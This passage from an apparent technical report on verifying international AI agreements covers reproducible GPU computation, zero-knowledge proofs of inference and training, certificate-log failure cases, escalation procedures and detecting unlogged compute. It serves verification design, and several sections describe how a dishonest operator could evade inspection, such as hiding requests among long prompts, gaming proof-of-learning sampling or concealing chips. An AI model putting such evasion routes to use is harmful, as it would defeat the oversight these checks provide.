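*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents the differences with a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. An honest re-run then matches the original bit for bit, even on a different type of GPU.

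RepOps slows computation. On an Nvidia A100, a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train with it, and an eight-billion-parameter version took 98% longer to run. The operator would have to use RepOps all the time, because it cannot know which records the inspector will draw. If every job took 58% longer, 100,000 accelerators would do the work of about 63,000. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas large models run on many GPUs at lower precision.

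*Verde* also describes a way to settle disagreements that would be useful even without RepOps, provided honest runs match exactly. Suppose the operator and the inspector have both run the same stretch of training and ended with different weights:

1. Each side gives a referee hashes of its weights at, say, 20 points along the way. The referee finds the first point at which they differ.
2. Both sides re-run the interval before that point and record hashes at closer intervals, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step.
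3. They compare hashes for each operation in that step and find the first one where they agree on the inputs but not on the output.
4. The referee carries out that one operation.

With 20 points per round, each side repeats less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources the model requires. Under an AI agreement, a neutral country with modest equipment could settle a dispute between two powers, although it would see the numbers that go into the disputed operation.

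### Reproducing the differences

Cankaya found that the differences are mostly predictable. He ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary, unmodified software. When he kept the type of chip, the batch size and the other details listed earlier the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, including on different physical chips of the same type.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their software used *atomic* additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Running the same compressed model with different software removed the problem, so an agreement could ban atomic additions.

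Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he checked in one attention block, a basic component of the four-billion-parameter model he tested. An inspector could use such a program to check the operator's work without trusting any AI chip. He estimates that checking 3,200 requests in a day would take about three large server processors based on raw speed alone, and at least ten times as many once the extra work of imitation is included.

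If the inspector requires an exact match, rounding differences can expose a hidden request. When an operator secretly adds a request to a batch, the batch size changes, which usually changes the rounding of the other requests. The content of the neighboring requests made no difference in any experiment, so the inspector does not need to see other customers' conversations.

Cankaya's results also show a gap in this evidence. While a model was reading a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the numbers it computed. An operator might therefore hide extra requests among long prompts. Cankaya cites a usage study in which the average prompt had about 5,400 tokens. Newer software that makes the numbers independent of batch size creates the same gap, so he suggests that an agreement could require software that keeps them dependent on it.

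| | Extra work for the operator | Result of a re-run | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Record the random seed | A statistical judgment | False alarms, weaker across different chips |
| Arun and colleagues | Run all work more slowly | An exact match | One GPU, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Cankaya | Record the setup and batch sizes | An exact match | Inference on Nvidia chips only |

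Exact reproduction looks like the best choice for inference because it gives a clear answer without slowing the data center. *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's account of its own commercial service, offers some support for this. It reports bit-exact results with negligible loss of speed when the developer controls the hardware and software.

### Testing training runs

Training is harder to repeat than inference. After each batch of data, a *backward pass* works out how to adjust every weight, and common software for this step still uses atomic additions. Developers can avoid them, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The penalty is much larger when a developer splits each layer across several chips, because the available exact settings reduce the communication speed between them by 64% to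 89%.

Earlier researchers looked for tests that did not require repeating the training exactly. In *proof-of-learning* (2021), the developer saves checkpoints during training and shares them with the verifier. The verifier assumes that honest training changes the weights only a little at a time, so it re-runs the stretches with the largest changes and accepts small differences in the results. Because this selection rule is public, a dishonest developer can make invented stretches less likely to be checked by keeping their changes small.

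*Proof-of-training-data*, which Shavit helped to develop, relies on models' tendency to memorize data they have just seen. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data that the developer says came immediately before it. Unusually high performance suggests that the model saw the declared data, but does not rule out additional data.

Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods, citing a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They think the methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks. A treaty between rival states needs something stronger, such as exact re-runs of randomly chosen stretches of the computation.

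### Proving a computation without opening it

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the operator can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. For example, the operator might prove that the model recorded in one commitment produced the reply recorded in another. The inspector could confirm this without seeing the model or the reply, so the check would not require a sealed room.

These proofs rely on checks that take much less work than the original computation. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C:

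```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50
```

The inspector picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by this pair gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by the original pair also gives 63 and 143, so the claim that A times B equals C passes. If the operator had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number would be 145 and the check would fail. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, while the check takes about 300 million. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random checks to numbers that stay hidden behind commitments.

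Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and then 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that an independent run of the public code, on a different version of the GPU, took about 1.9 times as long. The paper also finds that published systems make the original computation 10 to 1,000 times slower.

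Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) compares proving time per parameter and token, and the table applies those rates to the zkLLM test.

| System | Time for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens | Hides the data |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 seconds (measured) | Yes |
| *Sable* | 13 to 20 seconds (scaled) | No |
| FlashProve | 15 seconds (scaled) | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from faster GPUs, and the scaled times are only a rough guide because the systems ran different models. Proofs on ordinary processors remain slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens.

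Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but a verifier that already has the whole reply can check every token in one pass, as Karvonen and colleagues do in their own method. A single 803-second proof could therefore cover the prompt and reply if they fit within 2,048 tokens together.

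Sampling makes the proving time manageable. At zkLLM's speed, 538 proofs of this size would take one GPU five days, or 100 GPUs a little over an hour. For larger requests, with 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens, FlashProve's rate implies about 50 hours on one GPU. Longer texts would probably increase that time, because the rate was measured on only 1,024 tokens. Re-running the same 538 requests directly would take about 11 minutes at full speed.

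Price may therefore matter less than what the proofs establish. Most proof systems convert a model's numbers to integers because their mathematics requires exact arithmetic. They prove the result of a rounded copy of the model, which may differ from the result the GPU produced and the operator logged. A proof about one reply also doesn't show whether the use was permitted, unless the operator also proves the output of a screening program.

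The choice of hash function also affects how much computation a zero-knowledge proof takes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each SHA-256 calculation adds about 7,500 equations to a proof. An inclusion proof with 30 levels would need at least 225,000 equations, compared with about 1,500 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. Parties that expect to use zero-knowledge proofs later could lodge a second root calculated with a function of this kind.

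Some methods save time by revealing a little information. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and opens a few random paths through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method relies on weaker assumptions than cryptographic proofs do, and each opening exposes some of the weights, though that would matter less in a sealed room.

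### Proofs for frontier training

Proving an entire training run takes far more computation, because it may contain millions of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier systems that prove each step in full. One of them, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image model with ten million parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. The researchers estimate that generating the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, based on adding up separate measurements of the main operations. The proof could help an inspector test what a declared model can do. It gives no evidence of how much computing power or what data the developer used, so an inspector cannot use it to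 verify a limit on training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of the training itself is feasible if the auditor checks only a sample of it. The developer first commits to the training data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, it hashes selected intermediate values at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step at random. The developer re-runs that step on its GPUs and proves that a random selection of the results matches the hashes.

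The proof would check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic instead of a rounded copy. For each large table of results, the auditor samples 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only 0.01% are wrong, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of detection. A sample of this size should be enough to expose a substituted computation, but not a few altered numbers.

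Each proof can also add the step's operations to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit. The inspector would then know, without learning the model's design, that the recorded run had stayed within the limit.

The design's proposers estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make training exactly repeatable. They say *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. The new figure is so much lower because during training the developer only hashes values, then proves a few steps afterward. Nobody has built the complete system, so the figure is still an estimate.

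The design would need changes to work with inspections every 90 days. The developer keeps only the weights from the last 100 steps, which already take up 81 terabytes. By day 90 it would have deleted nearly all the weights an inspector might ask for. The developer would have to store far more, or rebuild the missing weights exactly from occasional checkpoints.

The design also does not yet cover training across several data centers, reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models now depend on the last two. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. Kaizen's ten-million-parameter result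 seems to contradict this, unless they mean proofs of the GPU's own arithmetic. If proving the backward pass turns out to be impossible at a useful scale, they expect to have to redesign the protocol.

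## When a check fails

An honest operator will eventually fail a check, because disks break, software updates damage files, and the inspector's equipment produces errors. Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling such faults from cheating. When a hash fails to match, the operator may have altered the record, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the inspector's software may have mishandled an unusual case.

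### What each failure proves

| Failure | What it establishes | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery does not arrive | The operator had more time to rewrite records | Power cut, network fault |
| The operator cannot produce a record | Nobody can check that record | Broken disk, lost salt or encryption key |
| A record does not match its hash | The record is not the data behind the hash | Damaged file, error in computing the hash |
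| Two signed roots conflict | The operator's key signed two versions of the log | Test system using the live key, stolen key |
| Re-execution gives a different result | The recorded inputs, setup and output do not fit together | Wrong batch size, chip fault, faulty test software |

Only two failures, a mismatched hash and a pair of conflicting roots, prove a discrepancy in the log itself. A mismatched hash does not show whether the record or the hash is wrong. Conflicting roots are stronger evidence of cheating because the operator signed both, but an operator can produce them by accident.

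The other failures call for investigation. Cankaya lists three explanations for a re-run that gives a different result: the operator gave false details of the setup, the equipment had a fault, or the computation was not what the operator claimed. A disagreement between the two sides' computers in the sealed room also triggers an investigation.

Under Cankaya's rule, an operator fails a challenge outright if data are missing or mismatched. But failing a challenge is not the same as breaking the treaty, and the treaty needs separate rules for what happens next. Cankaya leaves those rules out of his design because they are partly political.

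### How often honest operators will fail

Large AI clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the running example's 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 interruptions a day, or two in every lodging interval.

An interruption stops a job but does not necessarily damage the log. Suppose, pessimistically, that each interruption also destroyed an hour of records from a server with eight accelerators. Over 90 days the operator would lose about 2.1 million records, or 0.016% of the total. An inspector who requested 538 random records, the number used earlier for 95% detection, would have an 8% chance of requesting at least one lost record.

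Interruptions can also make accurate records look odd. A developer usually restarts an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint and repeats the steps completed since then, so the log shows some work twice. An inspector who didn't expect this might mistake the extra hours for a hidden job.

Rare faults add up over many checks. If one honest record in 10,000 fails, the chance of at least one false alarm in 538 checks is

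1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>538</sup> ≈ 5.2%

At this rate, if inspectors visit each of 20 such data centers four times a year under an agreement, they will get about four false alarms a year. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% per visit, the operator would have to reduce the failure rate to about one record in 54,000.

### What went wrong in certificate logs

Certificate Transparency logs give the best evidence of how hash trees fail in practice, because their operators publish incident reports. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's life. He attributes two to cosmic rays and one to a security breach. Most of the others came from poor software design, such as unsuitable databases. He could not establish the cause of four.

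None of the causes he lists involves dishonesty by the operator. This is only weak evidence about treaty logs, since a company that runs a certificate log has much less to gain from cheating than a state hiding a training run.

In six of the failures, a log issued a receipt for a certificate and then never added the certificate. Ayer recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored a root that covers the certificate. He estimates that this and his other recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. An inspector should likewise store a root safely before signing a receipt for it.

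Four of the failures involved inconsistent roots, and Ayer traces several of these to mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test system. In 2020 another operator connected a test log to the live log's database. A treaty should require a separate key for every test system, so that an operator whose roots are inconsistent cannot easily blame a test.

### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

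DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, lost a log called Yeti 2022 because of a single flipped bit. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring program calculated the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it differed from the root DigiCert had signed. His *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how he traced the problem to one entry. He calculated the entry's correct hash and flipped each bit in turn until the result matched a hash in the tree.

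The certificate was intact, but DigiCert could not repair the log. It had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a certificate to fit a given hash. Google's Chrome browser stopped relying on the log for new certificates. O'Brien (2021) stressed in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault.

The same could happen to a treaty operator, leaving it with a perfect record that fails its check. The easiest protection is to have a second machine recalculate each root from the stored records before the operator lodges it. The running example's six million records and their salts come to 1.4 gigabytes an hour, which one processor core could hash in about three seconds.

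If an error did slip through, it would probably do less harm than it did to the Yeti certificate log. Anyone who recalculates a whole certificate log runs into the bad entry, but an inspector who opens a different record still gets a valid inclusion proof, because the proof and the root were calculated with the same wrong hash. An error higher in the tree would be much worse, since it could leave millions of records without a valid proof.

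Ayer's method could also restore a damaged record. A 200-byte record and its 32-byte salt contain 1,856 bits, so a computer can try flipping each bit, and each of the 1.7 million pairs of bits, in moments. If one attempt matches the lodged hash, the inspector has recovered the original.

A one-bit difference between a log entry and the committed version would not prove that the damage was accidental. In standard text encoding, the characters `0` and `1` differ by one bit. If those characters marked a job as idle or training, an operator that changed a record from training to idle would leave the same trace as a cosmic ray that flipped the bit. But the inspector would still recover the original entry, and the parties could agree on job labels that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit could not turn one label into another.

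Web users didn't notice when the Yeti log failed, because browsers require receipts from several logs. At the time, a 180-day certificate needed two receipts, and earlier three-year certificates had needed five. A data center could get similar protection from two independent logging machines, each with its own records and roots.

### The possible key theft at CT2

In May 2020 an intruder broke into another DigiCert log, CT2, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) reported for DigiCert that the intruder could have requested the log's signing key. He doubted that this had happened, because the intruder was openly running other programs and did not seem to know the key was accessible. But he had no proof, so he recommended assuming that the intruder had taken the key and distrusting everything after the last root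 known to be good.

In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) explained that Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it cannot distinguish accidental from intentional log misbehavior. Chrome could be this strict because every affected certificate also had a receipt from another working log. A treaty that treated every fault as deliberate would have no equivalent backup.

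Rowley's cut-off would work well for a treaty log. If a thief takes the operator's key at 14:20 on day 31, the inspector already holds the 14:00 root, which the thief can't change, so only later records are in doubt. The operator then needs a new key, and the inspector can open more records from the period before the replacement.

If two countries discover that they hold conflicting roots, a dishonest operator might claim that a thief signed one of them with a stolen key. An agreement can discourage this by requiring operators to report a suspected key theft within hours. A report made only after the countries have compared roots should carry little weight.

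### The missed deadline at Aviator

Google had promised that its Aviator log would add every certificate within 24 hours. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that the delay rose over three days from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours. A few customers had submitted an unusually large number of certificates, with no malicious intent, and Google's protection against flooding did not activate in time.

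The incident started an argument about zero tolerance. Tom Ritter thought that a compromised key justified removing a log at once, but that a missed deadline should count as one of two or three strikes. He feared that harsher rules would discourage people from running logs. Ben Laurie of Google objected that no log could obey the existing rules during a flood of valid certificates, because it would have to fall behind or turn customers away. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team replied that a log could turn some away, as long as it was available 99% of the time.

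In *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* (2016), Sleevi announced that Chrome would not disqualify a log for a single missed deadline, though he called a split view unforgivable. Google still closed its Aviator log to new certificates, because some people would suspect Chrome of favoring it. Treaty parties will face the same suspicion whenever they excuse an ally, so they should agree on the penalties before anyone misses a deadline.

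Sleevi also wrote that operators can use downtime to hide mistakes, which is one reason for the 99% rule. In the running example, that rule would excuse 21 of the 2,160 deliveries between visits. If the operator missed all 21 in a row, it would have most of a day to rewrite records, so an agreement should limit the number of consecutive missed deliveries as well as the total number missed.

The limit must still allow for ordinary faults. *2015-10-06 Google Log Outage Incident Report* (Eijdenberg, 2015) describes an internet addressing fault that made four Google logs unreachable for 5 hours and 20 minutes. An outage of that length would delay five or six hourly deliveries.

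### The log sealing in journald

A flawed logging system can also pass checks that it should fail. Many Linux computers keep their logs with the program systemd-journald, which can seal old entries to stop intruders from altering them unnoticed. The sealing relies on forward security, as do the changing keys described earlier. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in the sealing, which they attributed to a gap between the mathematical model of the cryptography and the way the program used it.

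NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could modify a sealed log file so that some views omit sealed messages. The entry is marked as disputed because the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. Dörre and Ottenhues later wrote that journald had adopted their patches.

Inspectors should display logs with their own program, never with the operator's software. The program should read the exact bytes that went into the hash and show every record it finds. Both sides should hire specialists to attack the logging and checking software before the agreement takes effect. If someone discovers a flaw later, inspectors may need to repeat checks the operator has already passed, which is another reason to keep old records.

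### An escalation procedure

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information. The time limits below are only examples.

1. Within an hour, the operator tries its backup copies. Any copy that matches the lodged hash settles the matter, whoever kept it.
2. Within a day, both sides repeat the check on different machines. If a re-run gives a new result each time, the test is unreliable. If every re-run gives the same result but the log contains another, the recorded output or setup is probably wrong.
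3. Within a week, the inspector opens 2,000 more random records, along with others from the same accelerator, job and hour as the one that failed.
4. Within two weeks, the operator explains the failure and hands over repair records and any broken part.
5. If the explanation is inadequate, inspectors make a special visit to examine the machines and question the staff.

The third step is necessary because one failure is weak evidence. Suppose an operator misreported 5,000 accelerators for ten days, as in the earlier example, making 0.56% of the records false. If the tests catch every false record they meet, 538 checks have a 15% chance of finding exactly one. An honest operator with one bad record in 10,000 has a 5% chance of the same result. The cheating operator is therefore only three times as likely as the honest one to produce a single failure.

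With 2,000 more checks, the honest operator can expect 0.2 failures and the cheat about 11. If three or more failures trigger the fourth step, the honest operator has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, and the cheat has about a 0.1% chance of avoiding it.

In the fourth step, the operator could falsely claim that a disk broke. It should therefore log faults as they happen and lodge those records with the rest, so that a disk that failed on day 40 appears in the log for day 40. It should also regularly recalculate the hashes of its stored records, because an operator that reports damage before the random draw is more believable than one that discovers it afterward.

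Without regular checks, damage can go unnoticed for months. Gable (2022) reported in *Oak 2022* that some entries in a certificate log had timestamps several days or weeks too late. Investigators traced the errors to a database migration more than three months earlier.

People also have to feel safe reporting mistakes. In the discussion of CT2, one participant asked which other systems the same staff and managers had worked on. Sleevi objected that engineers who fear blame will not help others learn from a failure. Inspectors have good reason to ask which other machines share a fault, but they can ask without naming the people responsible.

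### Two ways to get it wrong

Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The inspector's tools may also be at fault. Hicks notes that whoever runs a system usually controls the list of its known errors. One of his examples is Horizon, an accounting system linked to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. Both sides should therefore be able to see every known fault in the checking software.

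The opposite danger is that a cheat passes off missing evidence as a malfunction. Suppose the parties excuse the loss of one record in 10,000. Over 90 days, that comes to 1.3 million records, or 21,600 chip-hours. In that many chip-hours, H100s at full speed could do about a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-3. The loss could be acceptable under an agreement that limits large training runs, but not under one that bans particular uses, because the same hours would be ample for planning a cyberattack with an existing model.

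Investigators may not always be able to attribute a failure to error or malice, though Cankaya wants every investigation to do so. Even for Yeti, nobody established whether a cosmic ray or faulty hardware had flipped the bit. An agreement therefore needs a rule for unresolved cases. For training limits, it could borrow one from compute accounting and treat every chip-hour that the operator can't verify as if it had gone into a forbidden run.

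One lost hour across the whole data center would then count as 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. About 28 such hours would use up the 10<sup>25</sup> operations allowed in the earlier example. A small fault would use little of an honest operator's allowance, and an operator who cheats would gain nothing by calling a large loss an accident.

To check compliance with bans on particular uses, inspectors would have to look at which records are missing. The agreement could require the operator to spread its records over ten disks in strict rotation. A broken disk would then remove every tenth record from every job. If all the records of one job disappeared but those of neighboring jobs survived, no single disk failure could explain the loss.

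## What the log cannot show about unlogged activity

Every check described so far starts from a record. The inspector can't draw work that the operator never recorded, whether the sample is 538 records or 538,000.

A lodged root proves only that certain records existed by the time inspectors received it. Showing *completeness*, meaning that everything the hardware did appears in the log, requires evidence other than the hashes.

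An operator can keep work out of the log by using chips the inspector doesn't know about, using declared chips during a gap in the log, or recording one activity while the chips do another.

| Case | Example | What the inspector finds in the log | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | 5,000 extra accelerators in a warehouse | Nothing unusual | An independent count of chips |
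| Gaps in the log | 5,000 declared accelerators write nothing for a week | Missing records | The log, if every minute needs a record |
| Wrong records | 5,000 accelerators train a model while listed as idle | Nothing unusual until a test fails | Re-runs, timed challenges, memory wipes |

### Accounting for every accelerator-minute

If the operator writes a record only when a job runs, an unrecorded job looks the same in the log as an idle accelerator. To avoid this, the operator in the running example must write a record for every accelerator in every minute, including minutes when it is idle, restarting or away for repair. The log must therefore contain 129,600 records per accelerator between visits.

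An operator that wants to hide a minute of training can then either omit the record, which leaves the hour with fewer than the expected six million records, or write a false one, such as "idle", which the inspector may sample and test.

Chips listed as out of service need particular attention because they could be working somewhere else. If the operator always lists 1% of its accelerators as "in repair", those 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days at the speed assumed below. A repair record should state where the chip is, so an inspector can go and look at it.

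A log can also be accurate but incomplete. An accelerator can run two programs at once, such as answering customers' prompts while using its spare capacity to train a secret model. If the log lists only the prompts and replies, an inspector who re-runs them may get a perfect match. Cankaya's batch-size test can expose an extra request in the same batch, but not necessarily a separate program, and sampling more records would not help. The inspector has to find out how much of the chip's capacity the declared job used.

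### Counting the chips

A rule that the operator must account for every minute of every accelerator's time depends on knowing how many accelerators there are. In the running example, the figure of 100,000 comes from the operator, and the hashes would still match if the operator had 105,000 and logged only 100,000 of them.

Inspectors need an inventory of chips that does not rely on the operator's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips, secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting data centers or monitoring chip factories, and then use cameras to make sure that none leave.

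Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers from the server. This too depends on keeping the chip's secret key from the operator.

Suppose the manufacturers' sales records show that the operator bought 108,000 accelerators. The log covers 100,000 of them. Inspectors find 2,000 spares in a sealed store and have watched the operator destroy 1,000 broken ones, which leaves 5,000 missing. Inspectors can calculate how much work the missing chips could have done, but their absence does not prove that the operator broke the agreement. Chips sold before the agreement, or smuggled since, are harder to count.

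The inventory must also link each physical accelerator to its records in the log. Otherwise the operator could move one accelerator to a hidden site and have another write records under both their numbers. Signatures from device keys would prevent this as long as the keys stayed secret.

Taps at a data center's boundary can't detect computing done elsewhere, because they record only the traffic of the buildings where they are installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, by Cankaya and colleagues, excludes undeclared computing resources entirely from the scope of its design. Strict monitoring could make the problem worse, because the more it slows or restricts declared chips, the more an operator gains by using undeclared ones.

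### How much a small gap can hide

Inspectors are unlikely to account for every chip-minute, so the parties have to decide how much unexplained time they can accept. Assume that each accelerator performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's full speed. Over the 7,776,000 seconds between visits, 5% of the running example's accelerators could perform

5,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

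The table compares published training compute figures for well-known models with the whole data center's capacity of about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. The research organization Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4, and the DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek reported.

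| Training run | Operations | Share of 90-day capacity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1% |
| Limit used in the earlier examples | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12% |

A 5% gap would provide enough computation to train DeepSeek-V3 more than four times, or about three-quarters of the computation used for GPT-4.

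To enforce a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share to less than 3.2%. Even 3.2% is too high, because an operator can save an unfinished model and continue training it after the inspectors leave. If it spread the run over four inspection periods, it would need only 0.8% of the capacity in each. If it also divided the work among 20 such data centers, it would need 0.04% at each. Dean and Larsen's estimated error of about 6% would be far too large. The agreement should require inspectors to add up unexplained hours across visits and sites.

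Random re-runs could provide some of this accuracy. By the earlier rule of 3/*p*, about 375 draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.8% of the log is false, and 7,500 draws would do the same for 0.04%. These figures assume that the tests catch any false record drawn, and they don't cover undeclared chips or hidden second jobs.

The allowance would also have to shrink over time. Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a developer can do with a given amount of computation. Unlogged computation that is too little to matter one year could be enough for a dangerous model a few years later.

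### Comparing recorded work with the hardware's capacity

Inspectors can look for hidden work by checking whether the recorded jobs needed all the time they took. Suppose the log lists 50,000 accelerators that spent ten days training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the assumed speed, the accelerators could have performed 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the difference of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> is enough to train DeepSeek-V3.

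The operator might have inefficient software, which a timed re-run of a few training steps could confirm. But an operator could deliberately write slow code for its declared jobs, so inspectors also need to know how fast those jobs would run with efficient code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating this speed for a given job and cluster among its open research problems.

Repeated calculations make the comparison harder. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can add about a third to the number of operations. In the example, that would raise the total to 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and explain most of the difference. A dishonest operator could claim to have repeated these calculations when it had not, and the finished weights would be the same either way. However, a run that keeps its intermediate results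 needs more memory, which leaves less room for a hidden job.

Models that serve customers are harder still to account for, because demand varies and chips often sit idle between requests. Cankaya suggests simulating each machine's use of memory, memory bandwidth and processing power, then comparing the simulation with the number of tokens the machine produced. Re-running requests would help, since the batch size indicates how busy the chips were. Cankaya says other researchers are working on such accounting but have not yet published their results.

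Petrie and colleagues propose sealed processors that could supply better data by giving inspectors receipts for the work each chip did. Inspectors could compare the total work on the receipts with the capacity of the chips in the inventory.

### Timed challenges

Inspectors can also give an accelerator a puzzle and time its response. This lets them test a log entry of "idle", which they can't check by re-running a computation. An idle chip should solve the puzzle at full speed, while one that is secretly training a model will take longer or have to interrupt the training.

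Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this idea on an Nvidia T4, a small data-center GPU. The GPU had to find an input whose hash fell below a target value, much as in Bitcoin mining. They measured how long this took with no other job running, alongside a language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory, and alongside one using about 9 gigabytes. The smaller model caused a moderate delay, and the larger one a longer one.

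The time such a search takes depends heavily on luck, because the GPU might find an answer on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Even the average of 300 puzzles would have a standard error of about 6%, so detecting a small hidden job would take many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues found much steadier times with puzzles whose steps the GPU must perform in sequence. They also proposed puzzles based on multiplying large matrices, which use the same circuits as AI models.

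Continuous puzzles consume a lot of electricity and would slow a chip's declared work. Memory challenges interfere less. The inspector fills part of the accelerator's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that must read the data in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a secret model, the operator has to fetch it over a slower connection. An H100 can read 10 gigabytes from its own memory in about 3 milliseconds, but it takes about 170 milliseconds to fetch the same amount from the server's main memory.

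A challenge could also cover all the memory that a declared job doesn't need. If a permitted model takes up 70 of an accelerator's 80 gigabytes, the inspector fills the other 10 with random numbers, leaving no room for a hidden model. *notes on software based compute usage verification* calls such methods memory exhaustion protocols and tries to define when they are secure. Its first definition requires the inspector to catch, with some minimum probability, any computation other than the permitted one, but the paper then describes this condition as too restrictive.

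Telling one server's memory from another's is harder, because data centers connect their machines with very fast links. Cankaya estimates that a server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory, and that fetching data from another server adds 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, response times would vary randomly by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. He therefore expects a timing device to detect the difference, but he knows of no demonstration of this. The device would have to be very close to the memory, and fitting one to every server would be expensive.

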